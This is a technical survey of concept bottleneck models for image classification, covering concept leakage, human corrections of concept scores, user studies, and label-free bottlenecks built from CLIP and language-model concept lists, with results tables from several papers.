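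To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes out of the concept list. They trained classifiers to predict those attributes from the true concepts alone, and from the true concepts plus the model's representations. The leakage figures below show how much the representations reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes, as a percentage of the total uncertainty. MPI3D contains images of objects that vary in shape, colour, size and position, and the task is to name the shape. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

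| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds leakage | Birds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Soft concepts | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
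| Minimal, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The MPI3D results show the problem most clearly. The listed concepts, such as colour and size, reveal little about an object's shape, yet the soft bottleneck predicted the shape with 99.9% accuracy. Hard concepts and the strongest penalty each cut this to about 25%. Nearly all of the original accuracy therefore depended on information that the concepts were not supposed to carry.

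On photographs, hard concepts lowered accuracy compared with soft ones, by 2.1 points for birds and 4.9 points for CIFAR-10. The leakage figures for hard concepts look no better than those for soft concepts because Almudévar and colleagues measured the representations before rounding, so the label predictor receives less leaked information than the figures suggest.

Concept embeddings leaked more than an ordinary network on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, but less on Shapes3D, another synthetic dataset. On Shapes3D they leaked 15.8%, compared with 18.1% for soft concepts and 45.5% for the ordinary network.

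The minimal model works less well on photographs than on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, its strongest penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell by 3.3 points. On birds, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but each figure varied by about a point between runs. The penalty reduced concept accuracy on birds only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult on varied data.

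### Measuring leakage across architectures

Researchers now distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

concept-task leakage = I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)

interconcept leakage = I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

The "black wing" score in the swallow example has 1 bit of concept-task leakage. If the score also rose whenever the model detected a hooked beak, and rose by more than the true link between the two features warrants, it would have interconcept leakage too.

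*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for four architectures. The dataset contains drawings of two types of robot, distinguished by a known rule based mostly on body parts. The concept list covers six kinds of foot, but the test set contains ten, so no concept describes the feet of 40% of the test robots. An ordinary network classified 88% of robots correctly.

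ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM, an energy-based model, learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, and looks for the combination that fits best. The last column of the table shows what happened when the experimenters rounded a model's concept predictions to yes or no. They did this only for robots whose predicted type was sensitive to the concepts.

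| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 0.0 points |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | −6.0 points |

The leakage figures come from a single training run of each model, so small differences mean little. Still, the two models that leaked most were also the most accurate, and they lost the most accuracy when rounding reduced their concept scores to yes-or-no answers. The plain concept bottleneck lost no accuracy because its label predictor, trained on true concept values, did not depend on the small amount of extra information in its scores.

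The energy-based model has almost no leakage because, before anyone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its settings give the fit between image and label a weight of 1 and the fit between concepts and label a weight of 0.01. The concept scores may carry only what their labels say, but they have very little effect on the answer. A leakage measure based only on the scores cannot detect that the model bypasses them.

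Leaked information isn't always useful, either. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on the concept embedding model's embeddings of robots with unlisted kinds of foot, and it was over 99% accurate at detecting whether the feet were pointed. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The model's label predictor was also trained only on robots with familiar feet, and it made little use of the information.

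### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists rarely capture everything in the image that bears on the label, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. This violates the assumption behind concept bottlenecks that I(y; x | c) ≈ 0, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. If the list lacks "scales", a model restricted to its concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles unless it gets the missing information another way, such as through leakage.

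The paper proposes allowing what it calls benign leakage. The representation should contain all the label-relevant information that the concepts miss, and the information about each concept should stay in a known place, so that changing the concept doesn't disturb the rest. Training replaces every predicted concept with its true value and penalises the remaining label error. This pushes the label predictor to read the concepts from the right place and the rest of the representation to supply what they leave out. Only the first condition follows from the mathematics. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the second follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions. In support of this, an ordinary network trained with the penalty but no separate concept loss had neurons that predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

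The main demonstration uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units alongside its 22 concept scores reached 73.3% species accuracy, while an independently trained bottleneck with the same concepts reached 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the final layers of the hybrid and the independent model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts shared 4.5. Without the new penalty, the hybrid and the independent model shared only 2.0.

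This is good evidence against the claim that leakage must ruin a concept model. But the comparison of weights shows less than it seems to, because five hundred small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid's accuracy is almost 26 points above that of the model without the extra units, so some of its predictions must depend heavily on information that nobody has named.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. But an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain why a model predicted a bird's species, even when the prediction is wrong, as long as the model used nothing else. The reply conflates this with explaining why the bird belongs to its species, which an incomplete list can't fully do. Someone who wants the best available prediction may reasonably choose the hybrid, but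 it gives only a partial explanation to someone who has to account for each decision.

The model can also use shortcuts, such as identifying a bird from its background. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a legitimate concern but sets it aside as a problem for neural networks generally. That is fair, but a concept bottleneck was supposed to make such shortcuts harder to use, and 500 unlabelled units make them easy to use again.

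### Opening a side channel on purpose

The hybrid's extra units are a side channel. A declared side channel is easier to handle than a leak inside a score called "black wing", because with a linear final layer a developer can report how much the channel contributes to each prediction. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt side channels from their definition of leakage because a model with one can legitimately outperform the best predictor that uses only the concepts. They regularise the channel so that predictions depend more on the concepts, and propose a measure of how much the model relies on the concepts and on the channel.

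Adding a side channel doesn't automatically remove extra information from the named scores, as the experiment with the spare unit for z showed. A developer can combine the channel with hard concepts, which limit each named unit to a yes or no and send everything else through the side channel. Havasi and colleagues tried this, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that they found the channel improved accuracy but made the model less interpretable and harder to correct through its concepts. The label predictor can come to rely on the channel, so a developer who adds one should report accuracy both with and without it.

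## What happens when a person corrects or relies on the concepts?

A person who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see what the model then predicts. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. It has three steps:

1. The concept predictor g scores every concept for the image.
2. The person replaces one or more scores with the true values.
3. The label predictor f runs again on the edited list and gives a new label.

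The model's weights stay the same, so it can make the same mistake on the next image.

An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which doesn't cause osteoarthritis but often accompanies it, so correcting a model that missed the swelling can still improve its prediction. If removing "narrow joint space" from the list lowers the predicted grade, we learn how the model uses that concept, but not what would happen if a surgeon widened the joint.

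If f takes yes-or-no values, the person can enter 1 or 0. Raw scores are harder to replace because no finite score gives a probability of exactly 1 under the sigmoid function. Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the concept's scores on the training images for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". In the miniature bird model, the birder raised the beak score from −0.5 to 1.5, which would be the right value if 95% of training images had lower beak scores.

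This keeps the new score within its usual range, but it works poorly for rare concepts. An attribute could make the list by occurring in as few as 10 of the 200 species. If 5% of the birds in the training data have an attribute and the model scores them all above the rest, the 95th percentile is roughly the lowest score among the birds that have it.

### Simulated corrections on x-rays and birds

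Koh and colleagues' intervention experiments used a program instead of people. It looked up the true concept values in the dataset, simulating an expert who never makes mistakes.

For the knee x-rays, the researchers first used a separate set of x-rays to measure how much correcting each concept on its own improved the grades. They then corrected the concepts in order, starting with the most useful. Correcting just two concepts cut the error (RMSE) from over 0.4 to about 0.3, whereas switching from the standard network to the best bottleneck lowered it by only 0.023.

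Most of the true concept values came from a single radiologist, whereas at least two radiologists read each x-ray for the grade. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they say careful human studies are needed to confirm this. The simulation may also overstate the benefit of corrections. Some of the "true" values are zeros filled in for participants who never reached the x-ray threshold for osteoarthritis, so a correction could give the model information that a radiologist would not see in the image.

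In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together. "Red wing" and "black wing" are separate concepts, but one correction set all the wing colours at once. This assumes that the person can say what colour the wing is, which is more informative than saying whether it is red. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts had been corrected.

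The true values for birds came from the species lists, so each correction gave the model more of the list that identifies the right species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that using these lists makes the results optimistic, though they removed some of this advantage by setting concepts to "no" when the relevant part of the bird was hidden. A person describing the photograph would often give different answers from the list. Saralajew and colleagues' classifiers identified far fewer birds from crowdworkers' actual marks than the bottlenecks did without any corrections. An expert birder would presumably give better answers than the crowdworkers, but we can't tell from the simulation how much better.

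### Why the most accurate bottleneck can gain the least

The independent model improved most with corrections in both experiments. On x-rays, it was slightly worse than the other bottlenecks before any corrections, but better than them once all ten concepts were corrected. On birds, the joint model had the best accuracy without corrections, but it was the only bottleneck that did not improve with them.

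The independent label predictor learned from true concept values, so a correction gives it the kind of input it was trained on. The joint label predictor learned from predicted scores, including any extra information they carried. The model described earlier gives "black wing" a score of 0.7 for swallows and 0.9 for crows. Correcting both scores to "yes" describes the wings more accurately but erases the difference the label predictor used to tell the species apart.

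Two further results from Koh and colleagues support this explanation. In the bird task, the joint model that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores was less accurate without corrections but responded better to them. In the knee task, when they reduced the weight on concept accuracy from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

The researchers also couldn't explain why corrections became less effective when a single linear layer replaced the small three-layer label predictor in the knee model, even though accuracy before correction was similar. A linear layer is easier to read, so the more readable model was harder to correct. Task accuracy and concept accuracy don't reliably predict how well interventions will work, so developers have to test interventions directly.

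### Choosing what to correct, and getting it wrong

The order of corrections matters when a person has time for only a few. In the miniature bird model, correcting the wing or belly score doesn't help distinguish a swallow from a shrike, because only the beak score separates them.

Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in a fixed order for knees, which ignores differences between patients, and in a random order for birds, which probably wasted many corrections on irrelevant concepts. They suggest choosing the most informative question for each image, but the person may not be able to answer that question reliably.

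A mistaken correction feeds directly into the label prediction. If the beak is straight but the birder enters 1.5, the miniature model switches from swallow to shrike with high confidence. Such mistakes are likely when concepts are vague. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently label the same items using the same definitions. The researchers initially agreed on 90% of labels for birds, but only 74% for emails, where the concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone".

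### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Correcting a concept to its true value can still make a model's predictions worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this in hybrid models with unlabelled units. They define harm as the average prediction loss after a set of corrections minus the average loss before any. The harm is partial if the person has corrected only some of the concepts, as is usual in practice.

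Their mathematical example can be restated as a model that estimates car repair bills. A dent adds 1 to the bill and a broken engine adds 3. The concept list includes "dented" but not "broken engine", so the model has to use its unlabelled unit to represent the engine's state. The unit could store 1 for a broken engine. But suppose it instead stores 1 if the dent score and the engine's state differ, and 0 if they match. The label predictor can still work out the engine's state by comparing the unit with the dent score.

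Now take a car with a dent and a working engine, for which the right bill is 1. The model misses the dent:

| | Dent score | Unlabelled unit | Inferred engine state | Predicted bill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | Working | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | Broken | 4 | 3 |

The correction fixes the dent score but leaves the unit at 0. The label predictor treats a 0 as a sign that the engine matches the dent score, so it now treats the engine as broken. If the model gets the dent wrong for 10% of cars, correcting every mistake raises the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. This is a full correction because the dent is the only listed concept, but with a longer list, the same problem can occur after a partial correction.

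The example also challenges Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage. The car model exactly meets the first, that information about each concept stays in its own place. It can also come arbitrarily close to meeting the second, that the model supplies everything the concepts miss, while the harm remains large. If the model gets the dent wrong for one car in 1,000 and a broken engine adds 100 to the bill, the unit lacks only about 0.01 bits of the information about the engine. Yet corrections raise the mean squared error from 0.001 to 10.

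Verghese and colleagues propose judging leakage by its effect on corrections instead. If R(S) is the average loss after correcting the concepts in S, they require

R(S ∪ {i}) ≤ R(S)

for every set S and every further concept i. In other words, correcting one more concept never increases the average loss, whichever concepts the person has already corrected. Leakage that meets this requirement is harmless to corrections on average, although a correction could still worsen the prediction for a particular image. To encourage this, they add a training penalty for any increase in loss after one more correction, using randomly chosen sets of concepts.

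They tested the new penalty on bird photographs, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts each. A program corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, using crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, which applies only to the loss after all concepts have been corrected, the average loss instead fell by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss still rose above its uncorrected level at some point. Adding the new penalty reduced this to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

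The harm was common but very small on average. The 91.2% counts any increase above 0.00000001. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. The harm tended to be larger when the concept list left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

The small gain from correcting all 50 concepts is more troubling. The crowdworkers' annotations are noisy, and the unlabelled units may already have supplied most of what the model needed. The new penalty doesn't ensure that corrections are useful, since a model whose predictions didn't depend on its concepts at all would satisfy it perfectly.

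Partial corrections can also cause problems in a model without unlabelled units. If a person marks a wing as red but leaves "black wing" at "yes", the label predictor receives a combination that may never have occurred in training. Correcting all the wing colours together, as Koh and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Doctors and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottlenecks with twelve doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was correct on 70% of them. Participants could adjust the model's concept scores with sliders and watch its diagnosis update. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis.

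In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Furby and colleagues divided them into eight groups, which differed in how accurate the model was and how much explanation it provided. Of the 52 people who could change the concepts, 23 did.

Overall, concept explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and found that this trust was sometimes misplaced. But each Blackjack group had only 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The dermatology experiment had no group working without the model or without concept explanations, so it can't show what either contributed.

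Furby and colleagues also cite a more encouraging study, in which the accuracy of a document recommender improved by 20–47% when users edited its concept values. This may be an unusually favourable case, because people know their own interests better than a model can estimate them.

### Emails and sparrows

The experiments by Bogani and colleagues are much larger and have the comparison groups that the dermatology experiment lacked. The researchers analysed results from 705 participants recruited online. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people tried to distinguish photographs of two sparrow species. Each person classified ten items, and in the groups with a model, the model classified eight of them correctly. The models had six concepts, which some participants could switch on or off.

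The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds ratio in the table is the odds for people who had support divided by the odds for people who had none.

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Model's label | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
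| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people in both experiments, and slightly better than the model's own 80%. People who saw only the label did significantly better than unaided people on emails but not on sparrows. Most of the measured benefit came from having a model at all, and the direct comparisons between seeing the label alone and seeing concepts as well were not significant in either experiment. The sparrow result is therefore only weak evidence that the concepts themselves helped.

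There is some evidence that concepts help people notice a model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people were right 55% of the time if they saw only its label and 68% of the time if they also saw fixed concepts. The sparrow experiment showed no such advantage.

Bogani and colleagues emphasize the results for people who used the editable concepts. About a third of those who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them from the sparrow experiment raises the editing group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). But this exclusion may simply remove less motivated people from the editing group while leaving them in the label-only group.

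Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement for emails. Their own estimates weaken this reply. The exclusion raised the odds ratio between editable concepts and the label alone from about 1.15 to 1.41 for emails and from 1.39 to 1.89 for sparrows, though the email result was not significant.

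People were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. If the model got fewer than about 29% of the email concepts wrong, most of the ones people changed already matched the dataset. Some of these changes may reflect reasonable disagreement, since language models produced the dataset's concept labels. Accuracy was higher when people edited concepts on sparrows (88% with edits and 79% without) but not on emails (82% and 83%).

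A simulated expert would have greatly overstated how accurate people are at this task. When Bogani and colleagues gave the sparrow label predictor the concept values listed for each species, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly, which is unsurprising because each of the two species has its own list. Real people who could edit the same six concepts were right 83% of the time.

Neither experiment showed that concepts increased overall trust in the model. On one trust question, people who edited concepts were less inclined than people who saw only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Editable concepts made people more confident than unaided people in their own answers about sparrows, but not about emails.

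Visible mistakes in the concepts may explain some of the lower trust. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment, people who couldn't edit the concepts tended to reject the model's correct labels more often when more of its concepts were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The two groups' trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own.

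## Can concept bottlenecks for images do without human concept labels?

Koh and colleagues' method needs a label for every concept in every training image. Crowdworkers made about 3.7 million judgements to label the bird photographs. ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, has over a million training images. Labelling them all for 4,505 concepts, the number in one model described below, would take more than 4.5 billion judgements. Few datasets have such labels. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks, and 72 of them used the same bird photographs.

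Since 2022, researchers have tried to get the concepts from other models instead.

### From labelled images to lists of phrases

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a finished image classifier and leave its weights alone. They remove its final layer and keep the rest, called the backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers z called an embedding. To add the concept "stripes", they take 50 images with stripes and 50 without, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups' embeddings. The vector c perpendicular to the boundary then stands for stripes, and an image's score is

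⟨z, c⟩ / ‖c‖²,

which measures how far its embedding extends in that direction. A new linear layer with few nonzero weights predicts the label from these scores. Despite the name, this is a real bottleneck, because the new model predicts only from the scores. It doesn't explain the original classifier's predictions.

The example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to annotate the training images. With CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, no example images are needed. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained to give an image and a matching caption similar embeddings, so the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as c. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers".

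On birds, their bottleneck reached 58.8% accuracy, against 61.2% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with concepts learned from example images, and to 60.0% with concepts from CLIP. They report that eight concepts were enough to match the original network on two skin-cancer datasets. That claim is fair for the first dataset, where the AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.947, but not for the second, where it fell from 0.821 to 0.736. CLIP is also less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue whitish veils", so medical uses still need labelled examples.

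Adding a side channel from the embedding to the label raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 69.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train this channel last so that it only corrects errors in the concept-based predictions, but they acknowledge that it can dominate the final prediction when the concepts are inadequate.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the concept list as well:

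1. Ask the language model GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name or another phrase, or a poor match for every training image according to CLIP.
3. Compute CLIP's similarity score for every pair of training image and remaining phrase.
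4. Train one linear unit per phrase on the backbone's embeddings, so that the unit's activation rises and falls with CLIP's score. Drop the units that follow it poorly.
5. Train a final layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

In step 4, training standardises the unit's activations and CLIP's scores, cubes every value, and maximises the cosine similarity between the two lists. Cubing leaves a value of 1 unchanged but turns 3 into 27, so images that match a phrase unusually well count most. CLIP only supplies training targets, so the backbone can be any network.

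Training takes less than four hours once the activations are stored. In the table, "sparse" means the backbone has a final layer with equally few weights but no concepts.

| | Concepts | Backbone | Backbone, sparse | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |

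Oikarinen and colleagues also report much higher accuracy than the post-hoc model on birds, 74.3% compared with 59.6%. Most of this difference seems to come from the backbone. Both papers describe a ResNet-18 from the same online collection, but the post-hoc paper reports 61.2% accuracy for it, while Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7%. In its own paper, each bottleneck is about 2.4 points less accurate than the backbone.

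A third design, LaBo ("Language in a Bottle"; Yang and colleagues, 2023), also gets phrases from a language model and selects a subset, but it uses CLIP's similarity scores directly as the concept scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) quotes its accuracy as 81.0% on birds and 84.0% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is 12 points above the label-free model's, but LaBo runs on CLIP and the label-free model on a ResNet-50, so the comparison is weak evidence about the bottlenecks. The same is true of the 80.0% on birds that *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) reports, mainly using a large version of CLIP.

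In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert existing classifiers into concept bottleneck models without CLIP or any labelled images. They tested the method on more than 40 classifiers and claim better results than supervised bottlenecks that use CLIP.

Discover-then-Name (Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to learn a set of directions from CLIP's image embeddings, then names each direction with the phrase whose text embedding is most similar to it. This avoids asking a language model which concepts should matter, but as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, users can't choose the concepts in advance. A direction also gets a name even when no phrase describes it well. Bogani and colleagues cite a later reproducibility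 study of the design.

### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

Some of the phrases in these models, such as "loud music" and "location" in the label-free model's lists, make little sense as visual concepts. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether this matters, because a layer with enough concepts can classify well whatever the concepts are.

Suppose a backbone's embedding has just two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the concept layer computes

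- "loud music" = z₁ + z₂
- "location" = z₁ − z₂.

If the best score for swallows is 3z₁ + z₂, the final layer can reproduce it exactly as 2 × "loud music" + 1 × "location". Any other two directions that don't lie on the same line would work too.

The same holds for larger networks. Suppose the embedding z has d numbers and the concept layer has k linear units. The concept layer computes W_c z and the final layer computes W_F W_c z, which is a single linear function of z. If k is at least d and the units' directions span the whole space, some choice of W_F reproduces any given linear classifier on the embedding. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers and the label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, so its concept layer need not remove any information.

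With fewer than d concepts, some information is lost, but less than one might expect. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, analyse a concept layer with random weights and no training. They compare the best classifier built on it with a target classifier that has weights w on the full embedding. For k < d, the expected squared difference between the two classifiers' scores is at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²,

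where λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows, and the difference is zero once k reaches d. This is because k random directions in a d-dimensional space capture, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of any given vector.

Tapli and colleagues tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They replaced GPT-3's concepts with 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "gsankm", or with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "magistrate". Linear bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of images correctly, compared with 88% when they used GPT-3's concepts.

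The experiment means that high accuracy is no evidence that the units measure what their names say. But the conclusion they draw, that such a model ignores its concept layer entirely, goes too far. If a unit does measure stripes, its weight in the final layer correctly describes how stripes affect the prediction, even though another set of units could have produced the same answer.

### Five concepts per class

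Random units work well when the final layer can combine hundreds of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (nonzero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes).

They recommend an NEC of 5, because a person can easily check five concepts. Displaying only a model's five largest weights isn't enough. When they deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, the label-free model's predictions changed on 49% of photographs and LaBo's on 81%.

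Their own model, VLG-CBM, also starts with a language model's list of features for each class, but it gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes in an image. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a confident box, which removes many non-visual ones. It turns the remaining detections into yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer. Training also uses crops of the boxes, so that the unit for "hooked beak" is trained on beaks without the rest of the bird.

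The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, with two backbones for each dataset. The last row gives the accuracy of the unconstrained backbone in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments, which used the same choice of networks.

| | ImageNet, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 18.0% | 25.4% | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| Label-free | 52.9% | 31.4% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
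| LaBo | 24.3% | 42.0% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| Unconstrained | – | – | 76.1% | 76.7% |

With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM comes within 3 points of the unconstrained backbone on ImageNet and within 1 point on birds. By comparison, the independent and sequential bottlenecks that Koh and colleagues trained on human labels fell about 7 points short on birds.

Limiting the weights greatly reduces the accuracy of random units in the first three columns, as intended. But in the last column they reach 68.9%, well above the label-free model and only 7 points below VLG-CBM. The backbone there had already learned to separate these bird species, so presumably even a random mixture of its outputs carries a lot of information about the species. When the backbone has already solved the task, accuracy isn't reliable evidence that the units are meaningful, even at a low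 NEC.

VLG-CBM's labelling method is another reason for caution. For a photograph of a crow, the detector looks only for features on the crow's list. If "hooked beak" is on the shrike's list but not the crow's, every crow gets the label "no hooked beak", whatever its beak looks like. As with the species-level labels in Koh and colleagues' experiment, a unit can then do well in training by recognising the species. NEC can't detect this problem, because if every unit detected just one species, the model would need only one nonzero weight per species and would look extremely interpretable.

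Explaining a decision can also take more than five concepts, even when each class uses only five. To see why the model chose swallow over shrike, a person has to compare the concepts for both, which could be as many as ten. Fully explaining the probabilities involves all 200 species.

### Adding a nonlinear layer

Tapli and colleagues instead replace the linear concept layer with a small two-layer ReLU network and train it to predict an image-text model's similarity scores. The final layer then can't simply undo the concept layer and recover the embedding.

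With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100-class task by about 25 points, to around 60%, which is still well above the 1% expected from guessing. A random string has a text embedding like any other phrase, and an image's similarity to that embedding depends on the image's content. The nonlinear layer makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts but does not prevent leakage.

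It also lowers accuracy when the concepts are sensible, from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues train the final layer to imitate a linear classifier that works directly on the embedding. This raised accuracy to about 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier it imitates. On Places365, the final layer trained this way reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the classifier. Imitating a classifier that has no concepts could encourage the final layer to exploit leaked information, and they say this still needs testing.

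Stronger backbones narrow the gap. With Perception Encoder, a recent image model, the bottleneck reached 96.1% on the 100-class task and the unconstrained linear classifier reached 96.6%, the smallest gap in their experiments. They don't report how many concepts the model used per class, so we can't compare this result directly with VLG-CBM's.

They also offer a way to reject bad concept lists before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities with softmax, and calculate the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, while the maximum, log 100 or about 4.61, means that all 100 fit equally well. With the image-text model SAIL on the 100-class task, GPT-3's concepts scored 3.66 and the Roman law terms 4.50. With CLIP, the same two lists scored 4.479 and 4.480, and on birds the Roman law terms scored slightly better than the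 human-written attributes. So the test works well with SAIL, but relying on it would be risky with CLIP, which most of these bottlenecks use.

### Do automatic labels agree with human ones?

A more direct check is to give people and models the same list of concepts and compare their labels. Debole and colleagues did this with CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They used computer-generated shapes, photographs of celebrities and the bird dataset. The first figure in each table cell is precision, the share of the model's positive labels that match the reference labels. The second is recall, the share of positive reference labels that the model also gives. Both are averages over concepts.

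| | Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The poor results on shapes are surprising, since these models can surely recognize red. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images are too unlike the models' training images. The good results on birds are less reassuring than they look because the reference labels are the species lists. All three models are also fairly small. Debole and colleagues expect that larger ones might do better but would make the process much more expensive.

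Bottlenecks trained on bad labels can still make good predictions. On the shapes dataset, the task was to detect whether an image contained a red pill. The label-free model learned its concepts from CLIP, which got most of them wrong, but its F1 score was 0.96. An ordinary bottleneck, trained on the true concepts, scored 0.99. On a leakage scale from 0 to 1, the label-free model scored 0.64 and the ordinary bottleneck 0.18. VLG-CBM leaked very little (0.06), but its F1 score was only 0.52.

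Debole and colleagues also measured how well the finished models predicted the concepts, but the results are harder to interpret because many of the AUC scores are far worse than guessing.

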